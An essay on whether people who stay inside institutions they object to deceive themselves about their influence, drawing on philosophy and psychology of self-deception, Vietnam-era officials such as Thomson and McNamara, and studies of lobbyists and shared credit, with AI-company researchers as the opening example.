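# Self-deception and overestimated influence among insiders who stay

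## What does it mean to say that an insider who stays is deceiving themselves?

People who object to an important part of what their institution does often keep working there, and many say they stay because they can restrain it from inside. The term "insider" here means someone who stays for this reason. Officials have reasoned this way about wars they doubted, and some researchers now reason this way about AI companies whose products they think could end human life. Critics tend to reply that these people are deceiving themselves. Philosophers, psychologists and evolutionary biologists have tried to work out what self-deception is, and their accounts make the charge much more precise than it usually is in an argument about someone's job.

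Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, gave an unusually full account of such reasoning. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, much of it studying how dangerous advanced AI might be, and was about to join the AI company Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. He put the probability that advanced AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that nobody, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for safely building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He was still joining because he thought the work suited his background and might be the best way he could help. He also felt worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than about one with it. If the job kept him from the public writing he wanted to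 do, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He admitted that holding company shares might distort his judgement, and he meant to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave.

Carlsmith was joining, not staying, so his essay records the reasoning before salary, colleagues and habit had much time to work on it.

### The beliefs behind staying

An insider who stays to restrain the institution usually believes that they have influence, that their successor would be worse, that they would leave if things became bad enough, and that they stay for these reasons rather than for pay, status or friends. These beliefs call for different evidence. The insider can partly check the belief about influence against past decisions. The belief about a successor concerns someone they have probably never met. The belief about leaving is a prediction about how they would act under pressure,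 and the belief about motive is a claim about their own mind. Any one of these beliefs can be true while the others are false.

Together, the beliefs about influence and the successor amount to a claim about *restraining effect*, which is how much less harm the institution does with this person in the post than it would with a replacement. An official who wins many arguments has little restraining effect if the next candidate would win the same ones, but even winning almost none may have a large effect if the next candidate would argue for the opposite. The effect can also be negative, for instance when a respected critic's presence reassures outsiders who would otherwise object. Carlsmith lists a similar worry, that safety-minded people who join a company signal more endorsement of it than they feel.

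Insiders can easily mistake a claim about their institution for a claim about themselves. In September 2026 Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, said that AI companies keep building partly out of fear of "less responsible" competitors, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Carlsmith's picture of a world without Anthropic is a similar claim about the institution. Even if both men are right, that would not show whether Anthropic would behave worse with someone else in Carlsmith's job. Carlsmith treats the two questions separately, and thinks joining could be right even if the company does net harm, provided that his own work there does good.

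He mentions Evan Hubinger as one of the people doing such good. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. When a colleague resigned in September 2026 with a public warning, Hubinger agreed with him that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also quotes his view that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence. Hubinger is plainly not hiding the danger from himself. But an insider who sees the danger clearly can still be wrong about their own part in it, and the charge of self-deception, where it applies at all, usually applies to what insiders believe about that part.

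The charge of self-deception is about why a person holds a belief. Two people in the same job may both think that their successor would be worse, one because she knows the likely candidates, the other because believing it lets him keep the job. This doesn't settle whether either of them should stay, since he may happen to be doing a great deal of good and she may be wrong despite having weighed everything honestly. Leaving can also be the convenient option, and someone who is tired of the place and has a better offer may find it convenient to believe that no insider can change anything.

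### Deception without a deceiver

Insiders who stay are deceiving themselves if they hold a convenient belief because they want it to be true, despite evidence they would otherwise accept. Philosophers traditionally modelled self-deception on lying to someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two paradoxes that this model produces. A liar knows a truth that the victim doesn't, so a person who lies to themselves would have to believe and disbelieve the same thing at once. A liar also has a plan to deceive, and it is hard to see how such a plan could work on the person carrying it out.

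The philosopher Alfred Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, removed both paradoxes by dropping the model. On his account, people can deceive themselves without intending to deceive or knowing the truth beforehand. Four conditions are together enough for a person to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief: the belief is false; the person treats the relevant evidence in a biased way because of what they want; that treatment causes the belief in the normal way, rather than through an unusual chain of events; and the evidence the person has better supports the opposite conclusion.

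Mele described several ways a wish can lead to self-deception, and each can occur in office life. A wish can lead someone to explain away unwelcome evidence. Mele's example is an academic who decides that the referees who rejected his paper misunderstood it, and an insider may similarly decide that management rejected a memo because of its timing. A wish can also lead someone to treat unwelcome evidence as support. In Mele's example, a student interprets a classmate's refusal to date him as playing hard to get. An insider whose objections keep failing may likewise take an invitation to the next meeting as proof of being valued. A person's attention can also drift away from painful evidence whenever it comes up. Finally, a person can search hard for support while missing contrary evidence close at hand, as when an insider remembers every clause they got into a policy but never asks whether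 anyone followed it.

Mele did not treat the fourth condition as strictly necessary, because someone who gathers evidence selectively may end up with evidence that favours the pleasant conclusion. His requirement that the belief be false is harder to apply to insiders, since nobody can observe what would have happened if another person had held the post. Mele based that requirement on the meaning of the word "deceived", and he allowed that biased thinking sometimes produces a true belief. When insiders claim to have had a restraining effect, an observer can often examine only how they treated the evidence.

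Richard Holton objected to the account on the grounds that a person might cheerfully admit to ignoring facts because they would spoil a cherished belief. An insider who says "I don't ask what the sales team does with it, because then I'd have to quit" is wilfully ignorant but is not mistaken about themselves. Mele later added that the self-deceived person thinks the belief came from careful, critical reflection, and is wrong about how well directed that reflection was. He also added that the person consciously thinks there is a significant chance the belief is false, which would explain the unease that often goes with self-deception.

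The other criticism is that people want many things to be true and deceive themselves about only some of them. Mele answers that the bias depends on what a person stands to lose by being wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and would hate to learn that its makers exploit farmers. He loses little if he wrongly believes that they don't, so he demands a lot of evidence before he will believe that they do. The same wish would bias him less if he worked for a fair-trade organisation and stood to lose his credibility. On this account, insiders are prone to self-deception because they would give up a career for nothing if they wrongly concluded that they had no influence, while much of the harm from wrongly concluding that they had it would fall on other people.

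The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception helps people deceive others, and von Hippel and Trivers (2011) developed the idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*. Conscious liars give themselves away and have to keep two stories in mind. Someone who believes the false story has neither problem, and may be punished less if the truth comes out. People who overrate themselves can also show more confidence than the facts warrant, which brings social rewards. An insider who stays has to persuade managers that the objections are worth hearing, friends that it is not yet time to resign, and recruits that the organization is decent.

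*Show me someone without an ego, and I’ll show you a loser*, a post by two researchers who set out to test the article's central prediction, quotes its 2011 admission that nobody had examined whether people deceive themselves more when they are trying to deceive others. Experiments since then lean towards supporting the theory. Alice Soldà and her colleagues asked some participants to convince a group of peers that they had done well at a task, and others to estimate their own performance as accurately as possible. Those with someone to convince were more overconfident, and the more overconfident people were also more persuasive. That comparison alone can't show whether the persuasion goal raised confidence or the accuracy goal lowered it, but Soldà also describes earlier work in which people who expected to persuade interviewers became more confident than those who didn't, by about five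 points on a hundred-point scale. Scientific American describes a study, co-written by von Hippel, in which people were paid to present a man called Mark as good or as bad. They took in information about him selectively, convinced themselves and then convinced others.

These experiments involved small stakes and short encounters, and no laboratory result can settle why a human capacity evolved. They do make it plausible that having to defend a belief to others strengthens it. The two accounts are also more compatible than their starting points suggest. Trivers originally assumed that the self-deceiver keeps the true belief somewhere out of consciousness. Mele pointed out that the theory doesn't need this assumption and would be better without it, since a buried true belief might still produce the sweating and stammering that self-deception is supposed to prevent. Mele describes how a wish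 biases the way people handle evidence, and Trivers and von Hippel offer a reason to expect more of this bias in front of an audience.

### Why a good argument is weak evidence

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed experiments on how wishes affect thought. Motivated reasoning, in the sense relevant to insiders, is searching for and weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one prefers. Kunda called the wish for a particular conclusion a directional goal, and the wish to get the answer right an accuracy goal. People with an accuracy goal generally think harder and use the methods they consider soundest, while people with a directional goal draw on the memories and rules most likely to support the conclusion they want.

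Kunda argued, however, that people accept the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that "would persuade a dispassionate observer". Bias enters as they search for evidence. They do not notice that they have recalled only part of what they know, or that they might have made an equally respectable case for the opposite view if they had wanted to reach it. Following two earlier psychologists, Kunda called this an "illusion of objectivity".

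Kunda showed this effect in an experiment that Mele recounts. She gave 75 women and 86 men an article claiming that caffeine exposes women to a serious breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the claim less convincing than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, the heavy consumers were if anything slightly more convinced. When the article described a milder danger, the gap between the women disappeared. The design answers an objection raised against this research since the 1970s, that apparently self-serving conclusions may simply follow from what people already believed. An insider with no wish to feel influential might likewise overrate their influence because the meetings they won are easy to recall. That would be a mistake but not self-deception. Kunda could vary the threat while everyone read the same evidence. A single career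 doesn't allow that comparison, which is a reason to be slow to accuse any particular person of self-deception.

So an insider's ability to give a sensible, well-organised case for staying is little evidence of how they came to believe it, since the honest and the self-deceived will both have one. Timing also seems to matter. In experiments by Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviews, people who knew in advance that they would have to justify their judgements showed less bias, while people who learned it only after seeing the evidence were no less biased than anyone else. Someone who first has to account for staying after five years in the post is closer to the second group. By then, they may also want to approve of their own conduct because of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs.

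Introspection isn't much help in identifying motives either. In the discussion under Carlsmith's essay, an Anthropic employee who held shares in the company wrote that they hardly noticed the money influencing them when they argued internally for commercially costly measures. Another reader replied that not noticing an influence is poor evidence of its absence. The employee conceded the general point but still thought the shares were a tiny factor. They considered the pressures of a stable high-status job, their social surroundings, and the appeal of having inside knowledge to be stronger. This is more believable than a flat denial of bias, but on Kunda's account a person could say it sincerely and still be wrong about the shares.

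### Signs of a self-serving belief

Neither the insider's argument nor their own sense of honesty settles whether they are deceiving themselves, so the better evidence is how their belief changes or persists over time.

A belief about one's influence is justified only if some results would count against it. If an insider takes every concession as proof of influence and every defeat as proof that the institution needs them more than ever, nothing that happens could count as a reason to leave. Carlsmith named one result that would count, the loss of his freedom to write. He was less definite about the company's conduct. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the AI race on its own, and a reader asked what conditions would make that right, quoting an interview with another Anthropic employee, Holden Karnofsky. Speaking for himself, Karnofsky had said that an AI able to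 do unlimited harm and showing concrete signs of malice would probably be enough to make him want no part in it. If the signs were unclear, his answer would depend on what a pause could achieve, and he did not think he could draw a line in advance. A judgement can be honest without a sharp threshold, but the cases an insider faces will probably be the unclear ones, where wishful thinking can most easily affect their judgement.

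An insider who credits their own memo when a launch slips by three months, but blames the market when the next launch goes ahead on time, is using two standards of proof. If they count a delay as evidence of their influence, they must count a launch over their objections as evidence against it, and about as heavily. On Mele's account, a biased person misreads evidence they would read correctly if they did not care about the answer. A rough check is therefore whether the insider would accept the same record from a stranger at a rival firm who claimed to be holding that firm back.

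The third sign, which takes longest to appear, is that the insider's reasons for staying keep changing but the conclusion never does. A person might stay to stop a project, then to make it safer once it goes ahead, then to be there when something goes wrong after the safety measures are dropped. Any of these can be a good reason, and circumstances do change, but the pattern should worry the insider, particularly if losing the old reason did not shake their confidence even briefly. Memory is an unreliable check, because the wish that led them to the new reason can also distort how they remember the old one. A dated statement of the kind Carlsmith published is harder to distort. If he is still at Anthropic in five years, he and anyone else can compare the reasons he gives then with the ones he gave before his first day.

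## How did officials who doubted the Vietnam War explain their decision to stay?

Few of the American officials who doubted the Vietnam War published their reasons for staying while in office. They explained themselves later, in articles, interviews and memoirs, when much of the country had come to see the war as a disaster. But they also left memos, and at least one of their colleagues kept a diary, so historians can compare their later accounts with what they did at the time. The war grew in steps. John F. Kennedy increased the number of military advisers in South Vietnam, and in 1965 Lyndon Johnson began a sustained bombing campaign against the North and sent large ground forces to the South. Some 58,000 Americans and millions of Vietnamese died.

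Later writers on insiders have relied most on James Thomson's account in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, asked how able and decent men had produced a policy he thought calamitous, and where the doubters had been. He wrote that the doubters had been inside the government, which had found ways to accommodate them.

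### How Washington lived with its doubters

Thomson wrote that an official's most important asset was his "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections that colleagues might one day say he was losing. To protect it, an official who doubted the bombing would let it pass at today's meeting so that the Secretary would still listen to him next month. Thomson called this the effectiveness trap. It kept people from speaking plainly inside the government and from resigning in protest, since anyone who left gave up even a small chance of preventing a few bad things. He thought officials were more reluctant to resign in Washington than in a parliamentary system, where a minister who resigns still has a seat to speak from. Even some of the most senior, rich and famous officials kept quiet for fear of losing their connection with power.

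The fear had some basis. Thomson later recalled that Paul Kattenburg, a diplomat who knew Vietnam unusually well, was saying by 1963 that the only way out was to leave gracefully. His superiors pushed him aside. So an official who kept quiet on a given day may have judged the situation correctly. But his influence could not restrain anything until he used it, and he could always put that off until a more important meeting. As the war escalated, decisions also became harder to reverse because there were now troops to protect.

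Doubters who did speak up got a friendly reception. Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters, and he thought it suited everyone because the dissenter wanted to stay in government and his colleagues wanted a clear conscience. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, became the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam, and his colleagues asked him for his views from time to time. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for righteousness and that the others felt they had given the dovish case a full hearing. Meanwhile, the escalation continued. Johnson reportedly greeted his aide Bill Moyers at meetings with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson's boss at the White House called him his "favorite dove", and Thomson confessed that the title had given him a considerable sense of dignity and acceptance.

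Thomson conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or had left before the autumn of 1966, but he had no way to know. Ball's own recollections offer little support for the idea. Whenever he raised concerns, he said, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, would "shoot me down in flames" with statistics, as Business Standard (2025) quotes him in a review of a new McNamara biography. In later years Ball explained that he had expected to do more good inside, and that his resignation would have made headlines for a day before everyone forgot it. He may well have been right about the headlines, but that would show only that leaving would have achieved little, not that staying achieved more. Ball eventually left quietly, so nobody found out what resigning in public protest would have done.

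The government also gave doubters public relations work. As opposition to the war grew, officials spent more and more time on it, and they thought that colleagues with doubts would be best at soothing doubting intellectuals. A senior colleague whom Thomson described as brilliant and humane spent three quarters of his working days drafting replies to important critics and receiving delegations of angry Quakers, clergymen and housewives. The doubters were told to keep such people from bothering the policy-makers, most of whom had no doubts. In September 1965 Thomson himself put together a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*. He asked for a question mark at the end of the title but was overruled. The doubters did this work well because of their doubts, but it is hard to see how it restrained the war. If it had any effect on the war, it made the war easier to carry on.

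Thomson thought the men in charge stuck with the policy for a different reason, which he called "human ego investment". People who take part in a decision acquire a stake in it, and the stake grows with every related decision. Early on, someone might have talked a self-confident man out of the policy, but later, changing his mind meant repudiating a series of his own choices. Psychologists have since studied this in experiments on escalation of commitment.

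The doubters also added to the escalation, sometimes by trying to prevent it. An insider who proposes a lesser evil to head off a greater one risks getting both. In late 1964 and early 1965, some officials at the State Department who strongly opposed bombing North Vietnam proposed sending ground troops instead, as something to bargain away at an early peace conference. Others, who dreaded another land war in Asia, wanted to bomb the North into negotiating. By the end of 1965 the United States was doing both, and no negotiations were in sight.

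### Thomson and Cooper on their own silence

Thomson said much more about himself three years later, in a long oral history interview for the LBJ Presidential Library (1971). His doubts could reach Johnson only through McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, who had little patience for general reflections on why the country was in Vietnam. Thomson did not know whether Bundy had ever passed them on. He had also asked to work on China and to stay out of Vietnam as far as possible, but he still became involved in the war. In the summer of 1964 a man from the Pentagon brought him a map of Laos marked with zigzag lines and code words, for routine clearance. Bundy's office told him to clear it if it looked all right to him, and he did. He realised only much later that he had been approving heavy bombing. "All I was was a junior Eichmann," he said, referring to the Nazi official who organised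 the transport of Jews to the death camps.

Thomson did have successes, nearly all on China. For more than four years officials had tried to ease the ban on Americans travelling there, but the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had blocked every attempt. In August 1965 the heart specialist Paul Dudley White, who had been President Eisenhower's physician, wrote to Johnson offering to help break the deadlock with Peking. Bundy and Thomson got White to write to Rusk too, proposing that the ban be eased for doctors, and then pressed Rusk for a recommendation, saying the President was interested. On 31 December the government relaxed the ban for the first time since 1950. The following July, Johnson rejected his staff's draft of a speech on Asia, and Moyers asked Thomson for another. In the version he gave, Johnson called for reconciliation with China.

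These are respectable claims to influence, since others had been trying to move Rusk for years and Johnson had turned down somebody else's draft. But they concern a different policy from the one that troubled Thomson, and Moyers put some tough language on Vietnam into the same speech. Successes like these can make it easier to stay, and a person can honestly list them when asked what good he is doing. Thomson said, though, that such moments of euphoria could not balance his deepening horror at killing with no end in sight.

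Even so, he did not describe his departure as a protest. He gave three reasons, which he said he could not rank: he needed to return to an academic career, and Harvard had made an offer; Bundy, the most interesting employer he had ever had, was leaving; and he despaired of having any substantial effect. Apart from a satirical piece, he then said nothing in public against the war until June 1967, some nine months after he left. He put his silence down to loyalty to the "good guys" still in government, some fear, and the hope of being invited back one day, so the effectiveness trap still influenced him after he had left.

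On his worst days at the White House, Thomson sometimes imagined calling reporters to the pavement outside, burning his pass in front of them and leaving the government. Then he would remember his files and wonder how to get them out of the building. He compared himself to Walter Mitty, the daydreaming hero of a James Thurber story. His friend Chester Cooper, a CIA man who had moved to Bundy's staff, had made the same comparison in his memoir *The Lost Crusade* (1970). Cooper described National Security Council meetings where Johnson announced a decision and then asked each person in the room whether he agreed. While waiting, Cooper would picture himself rising slowly and telling the President that he most definitely did not. When his turn came, he would say that he agreed.

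The historian Jonathan Colman writes in *Lost Crusader?* that Cooper did try to halt the escalation and later moved to the State Department to work for a negotiated peace, with few results. Cooper had not fooled himself about the war. In the scene he describes, he knew what he thought, but his yes misled the President, who heard one more adviser agree. He was more likely to be deceiving himself in believing that his private objections to Bundy could make up for saying yes in the meeting.

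### Why a worse policy can make leaving harder

The economist Albert Hirschman discussed Thomson's article in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), his study of when people leave a declining organisation and when they stay and complain. Unlike a customer who switches soap brands and no longer has to care how good the old one is, an official who resigns over a war still lives in a country at war. Hirschman called this kind of harm a public evil, the counterpart of a public good such as clean air, because people can't escape it by leaving the organisation that produces it.

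If leaving will not free the official from the harm, he has to ask whether the harm will be greater once he has gone. If he thinks it will, he has a reason to stay, however miserable he is. While a customer is more likely to leave as quality falls, the official may become less likely to leave as the policy gets worse, because there seems to be more for him to prevent. His sense of duty grows as well, and each month he stays makes the next month's decision harder.

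The reasoning is valid if the official's influence holds up. Suppose he prevents 5 per cent of the harm his government would otherwise do. If that harm doubles and he still prevents 5 per cent, he is twice as useful. But a government often gets worse because it has stopped listening to people like him. If his share falls to 1 per cent while the harm doubles, he prevents less than half as much as before, just when his presence feels most necessary. He can read about the growing harm in the newspapers, but he has to infer his shrinking share from evidence he would rather not look at.

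Hirschman thought this reasoning usually served to justify opportunism, and that it even let an official see himself as a secret martyr. But he granted that when a state can do catastrophic harm, having a few doubters inside during a crisis may matter a great deal. He suspected that Washington had too many doubters who stayed. He also saw more clearly than Thomson how domestication weakens a dissenter. Once everyone knows what the official doubter will say, they can discount it in advance, and by agreeing to be a team player he gives up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign.

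In *The Fog of McNamara* (2025), Fredrik Logevall, a historian of the war, argues that if more senior officials were prepared to resign for their convictions, citizens could be sure that those who remained believed in what they were doing. He also recognizes that officials have reasons to stay, since one who quits invites accusations of disloyalty or weakness and may lose both the argument and his reputation.

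### McNamara's reasons and McNamara's influence

McNamara ran the Defense Department from 1961 until February 1968 and was the public face of the war for most of that time. In his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995), he gave several reasons for not resigning in protest. He argued that a cabinet member's authority comes from the president, so using his public standing against Johnson would have violated his responsibility to the president and his oath to uphold the Constitution. He also cited his personal loyalty to Johnson, and wrote that he believed until the day he left that he could influence Johnson's decisions.

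The constitutional argument is a matter of principle, and it is at most a reason not to campaign publicly, since a cabinet member can always leave quietly. Historians can check the claim about influence. Aurélie Basha i Novosejt (2019) did so in *McNamara in Crisis, 1966–1968*, using the diary of John McNaughton, one of McNamara's closest advisers. She dates the decline of McNamara's influence to the failure of a bombing pause at the start of 1966. That April he told McNaughton that he wanted to order the troops out so badly that he could hardly stand it. Through the spring he urged Johnson to hold off on further bombing while a retired Canadian diplomat explored the chances of talks. By June he had given way. At a meeting that McNaughton considered staged, he observed that no senior military leader recommended anything except going ahead with strikes on fuel depots. Alone with Johnson, he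 said that what they were doing scared him.

In October 1966 McNamara came back from Vietnam and spoke glowingly of operations there, while he and McNaughton prepared a report telling the President that efforts to win over the countryside had gone backward. During 1967 Johnson restored bombing targets that McNamara had struck out. He also approved a limited anti-missile system, one of the few things McNamara had said he would fight Johnson hard on. McNaughton wrote of his boss's "diminution of power, of influence", and McNamara expressed surprise that he was still in the job. On 1 November McNamara sent Johnson a paper proposing to cap American forces and gradually hand the fighting to the South Vietnamese. In an added note, he said he had not shown it to Rusk or the other senior advisers because it might not fit the President's own views. The same day Johnson had McNamara brief a group of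 elder statesmen on the bombing without giving them his own opinion. McNamara said he never got a reply to the paper. Four weeks later Johnson announced that McNamara was going to the World Bank. McNamara wrote in his memoir that he did not know whether he had quit or been fired, but Basha i Novosejt has no doubt that Johnson fired him.

So the claim to have had influence until the end looks weak for late 1967 but stronger for the months before. In May of that year, McNamara argued against a request for another 200,000 troops and an extension of the war into neighbouring countries. Johnson sent far fewer troops and never approved the military's proposal to mine the North's main harbour. But others also urged caution, and Johnson himself feared a war with China, so nobody can say how much of this restraint was due to McNamara.

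McNamara's replacement is an awkward example for anyone who stays because the next person would be worse. Clark Clifford took over in early 1968 and, as Logevall notes, soon came to share McNamara's grim view of the war. That spring Johnson turned down a large troop increase, cut back the bombing and moved towards talks. McNamara could not have known this a year earlier, and Clifford was helped by events that came too late for McNamara. The Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam, had shocked the American public, and a run on gold had made the cost of more troops plain to the President's other advisers.

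The records also complicate the appeal to loyalty. While serving Johnson, McNamara met regularly with Senator Robert Kennedy, the President's most feared rival, and contributed to his public criticism of the war. It is odd that McNamara's code of loyalty permitted this but forbade an open break. Its main effect was to keep information from the public and Congress. In her book's *Conclusion*, Basha i Novosejt argues that his loyalty led him to withhold both his doubts and facts that Congress needed for constitutional oversight. She also suggests that Johnson kept him on because he would be a greater political danger outside the administration.

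McNamara does seem to have believed at the time that he was needed. In May 1966 he gave a speech in Montreal questioning the idea that security is mainly a military matter. Some months later he told Harvard professors in private that his job was "keeping the lid on Vietnam", and that the speech had set him back a good deal in that battle. He was describing the effectiveness trap from the inside, nearly thirty years before his memoir. Basha i Novosejt finds that in 1967 he still felt obliged to stay for as long as the war went on and he believed he could hold back more drastic military choices. By then he was seeing more and more evidence against that belief. On Mele's account, self-deception also requires that a wish made him misread that evidence. The record is less clear on this point, since his surprise at still being in office suggests that he had noticed some of it.

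### How far to trust the memoirs

Some of this testimony is believable because it doesn't flatter the men who gave it. Cooper gained little by admitting that he said yes, or Thomson by telling an archivist about the map of Laos. But after 1968 it was respectable to have doubted the war, so a man who confessed to silence was also reminding his readers that he had been right. Accounts differ on when McNamara began to doubt. According to an account of his life published by Stanford University (2025), he gave up on a military victory as early as 1965, but in an oral history he said he didn't think he had ever believed in one. An earlier date makes him look more perceptive, but it also makes it harder to excuse the troops he went on sending.

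Hindsight also makes events seem neater than they were. In 1968 Thomson wrote that Johnson had explicitly asked his advisers for every option on Vietnam in the summer of 1964, and that the advisers lost the last and most important chance to get out by failing to supply them. He was less certain in his LBJ Presidential Library interview. He said the meeting might have been in August or September, or possibly November, and that Johnson had also said how important it was to have the military aboard. Thomson added that you often hear what you want to hear. He had taken notes that day, but they were in the National Archives.

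Cooper's silence may have mattered less than his story suggests. Thomson recalled that Cooper did not attend the meetings behind the major decisions of 1964 and 1965, and learned from Bundy afterwards what had happened. Cooper and Thomson may have had different meetings in mind, since Johnson could easily have polled a larger group on something he had already settled with a few advisers. If so, Cooper's dissent would have come too late to change the decision.

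*McNamara in Winter* (2016) quotes Errol Morris, who filmed McNamara for the documentary *The Fog of War*, as saying that the film sometimes seemed to have two characters, "the 85-year-old McNamara speaking to the 45-year-old McNamara". In a memoir, too, an older person describes a younger self. The writer can say which reasons he is now willing to defend, but even if he is trying to be honest, he is a poor witness to how much each reason mattered to him at the time.

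The official papers can also mislead. McNamara signed recommendations that did not reflect what he privately thought, and a historian who had only those would take him for a straightforward hawk. Some dissent never reached the files. Thomson recalled that Bundy told Cooper to write any thoughts about peace negotiations by hand so that there would be no copy.

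## Do insiders overrate their own influence?

McNamara's case can't show whether people in his position usually overrate their influence. To find that out, researchers need to ask many people how much they influenced a decision and check the answers against what happened. The closest field study is of Washington lobbyists, who are not insiders but also try to influence other people's decisions for a living.

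### Lobbyists who lost and said they had won

In *Biased self-perception in an elite epistemic community*, Lyons, McKay and Reifler reanalysed interviews with 776 lobbyists that other researchers had conducted for a 1993 book. The interviewers had shown each lobbyist a list of prominent proposals on agriculture, health, energy or labour, 77 in all, and asked them to pick up to five they had worked on closely. For each one, the lobbyist said which side their client or organisation had taken and whether it had achieved all, most, about half, few or none of its objectives. Lyons and colleagues then looked up whether the proposal had become law.

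Lobbyists whose side had lost still said in 32 per cent of their answers that the client had achieved most or all of its objectives. The opposite mistake was about half as common, with lobbyists whose side had won answering "few" or "none" 17 per cent of the time. The interviews were anonymous, so the lobbyists had little reason to boast.

Some of the claims after a loss may have been fair. The researchers went strictly by the wording of each proposal, and a lobbyist who failed to stop a bill might have got its worst clause removed first, as many insiders say they do. That explanation fits less well with the 16 per cent of answers after a loss that claimed *all* the objectives had been achieved.

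In a second test, the researchers compared each lobbyist's answer with the average answer of everyone on the same side of the same proposal. On both tests, lobbyists rated their success higher if they earned more, had worked in Congress, lived in or near Washington, or handled a broad range of issues. Lobbyists at the 99th percentile of income were predicted to be 15 percentage points more likely than those at the 66th to say they had achieved most or all of their objectives. Experience in Congress and living near Washington each added about 5 points. None of these factors was associated with winning more often, and lobbyists who lived near Washington won less often.

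Lobbyists for public interest groups were 11 points less likely to claim they had achieved most or all of their objectives, although they lost less often than other lobbyists. Lyons and colleagues suggest that these lobbyists come to think of themselves as underdogs. A junior researcher who is used to losing arguments about safety may resemble them more than the well-paid former congressional aides. But these findings are a poor basis for judging any individual, because all the traits and activities together explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in how lobbyists rated themselves against others on their side.

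The interviewers also asked about the client's success, not the lobbyist's part in it. A lobbyist who opposed a bill could truthfully say that the client got everything it wanted, even if the bill died for unrelated reasons. The study can therefore show when lobbyists misjudge whether they won, but not when they wrongly believe they caused a win. Insiders who point to a delayed launch or a softened policy are more at risk of the second mistake. Psychologists have studied something closer to it in experiments on shared credit.

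### Credit for shared work

In 1979 Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked married people how much of various household activities they were responsible for. The two spouses' shares added up to 103 per cent on average, according to *Who's Really Doing the Work* (Schroeder, 2017). The spouses also claimed too large a share of starting arguments and making a mess, which is hard to explain by vanity. A simpler explanation is that people notice and remember what they do themselves better than what others do.

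If so, the error should grow with the size of the group, because each extra member does more work that the others don't see. Schroeder, Caruso and Epley tested this prediction in *Many hands make overlooked work*. In business school study groups with eight or more members, the members' claimed shares of the work added up to more than 140 per cent. Since people who end up in large groups may differ from people in small ones, the researchers also randomly assigned 339 visitors at a Chicago museum to teams of three or six. Each person squeezed a handgrip as often as they could in a minute, while a counter recorded the squeezes. Members' claims added up to 104 per cent in teams of three and 114 per cent in teams of six. In teams of six whose members had not first estimated everyone else's share, the claims added up to 123 per cent.

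These totals make the individual mistakes sound larger than they were. If six people claim 114 per cent between them, each claims 19 per cent on average instead of about 17. In a group of eight that claims 140 per cent, the average claim is 17.5 per cent instead of 12.5, a more serious error because the average share is inflated by two fifths. Hundreds of people may affect a decision in a government department or a large company, so an insider's share could be small and the proportional error large. Schroeder also reports that groups of two workers and a manager claimed a higher total (120 per cent) than groups of three workers (110 per cent). Many insiders advise on or review other people's work, which makes their own share especially hard to judge.

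Little of this looks like self-deception, since few people care how good they are at squeezing a handgrip. But if insiders overrate their part only because they remember their own actions best, they should overrate their part in the harm as well. Memory doesn't fully explain why someone would claim a fifth of the credit for delaying a product but no responsibility for its eventual release.

People overrate their own share less when they think about their colleagues. Business students who listed the names of their group's members before judging their own share claimed less than students who did not. But in four experiments, Caruso, Epley and Bazerman, in *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*, found that considering other people's contributions left high contributors less satisfied, and less keen to work with the group again, than low contributors.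 If insiders react the same way, thinking honestly about everyone's work may discourage the biggest contributors most.

### Does supervising or having power inflate the estimate?

Insiders often have a chance to comment on a policy before it is final, and doing so may make them think better of it. The organisational researcher Jeffrey Pfeffer and his colleagues recruited 282 business students to help design a wristwatch advertisement. The students expected to play either managers or subordinates, but all of them played managers. According to Buell (1997), who described the experiment for Stanford's business school, the more involved and in control a manager felt, the better they thought of the finished advertisement and of their own managerial ability, even though everyone judged the same advertisement. Pfeffer, Cialdini and colleagues (1998), in *Faith in Supervision and the Self-Enhancement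 Bias*, also found that people rated the advertisement higher if they believed someone had supervised it more closely, even when they had not been the supervisor. An insider's colleagues may share the illusion, so their praise for a policy is weak evidence that the insider's review improved it.

Effort can mislead people in a similar way. Knowledge at Wharton's *The Input Bias* describes an experiment in which people rated two presentations. They scored one 21 per cent higher and the other 12 per cent higher when they believed the speaker had spent more than eight hours preparing it rather than 37 minutes. They were judging someone else's effort, but an insider who has spent three weeks on a memo knows exactly how much work went into it and much less about what it changed.

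The evidence that power gives people a false sense of control is weaker. Nathanael Fast and his colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had just recalled a time when they held power were more eager to roll a die themselves when a prize depended on the number. The researchers took this to mean that power makes people think they can control chance. But people may want to roll a die without believing that it improves their odds. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) raised a similar objection to older lottery experiments, in which people were reluctant to give up a ticket they had chosen. Those people might have liked the ticket, or dreaded watching it win for someone else. In 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, Klusowski and colleagues found that choosing an option does not create an illusion of control. In one, people bet 21 cents on average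 whether they picked their own number or were assigned one.

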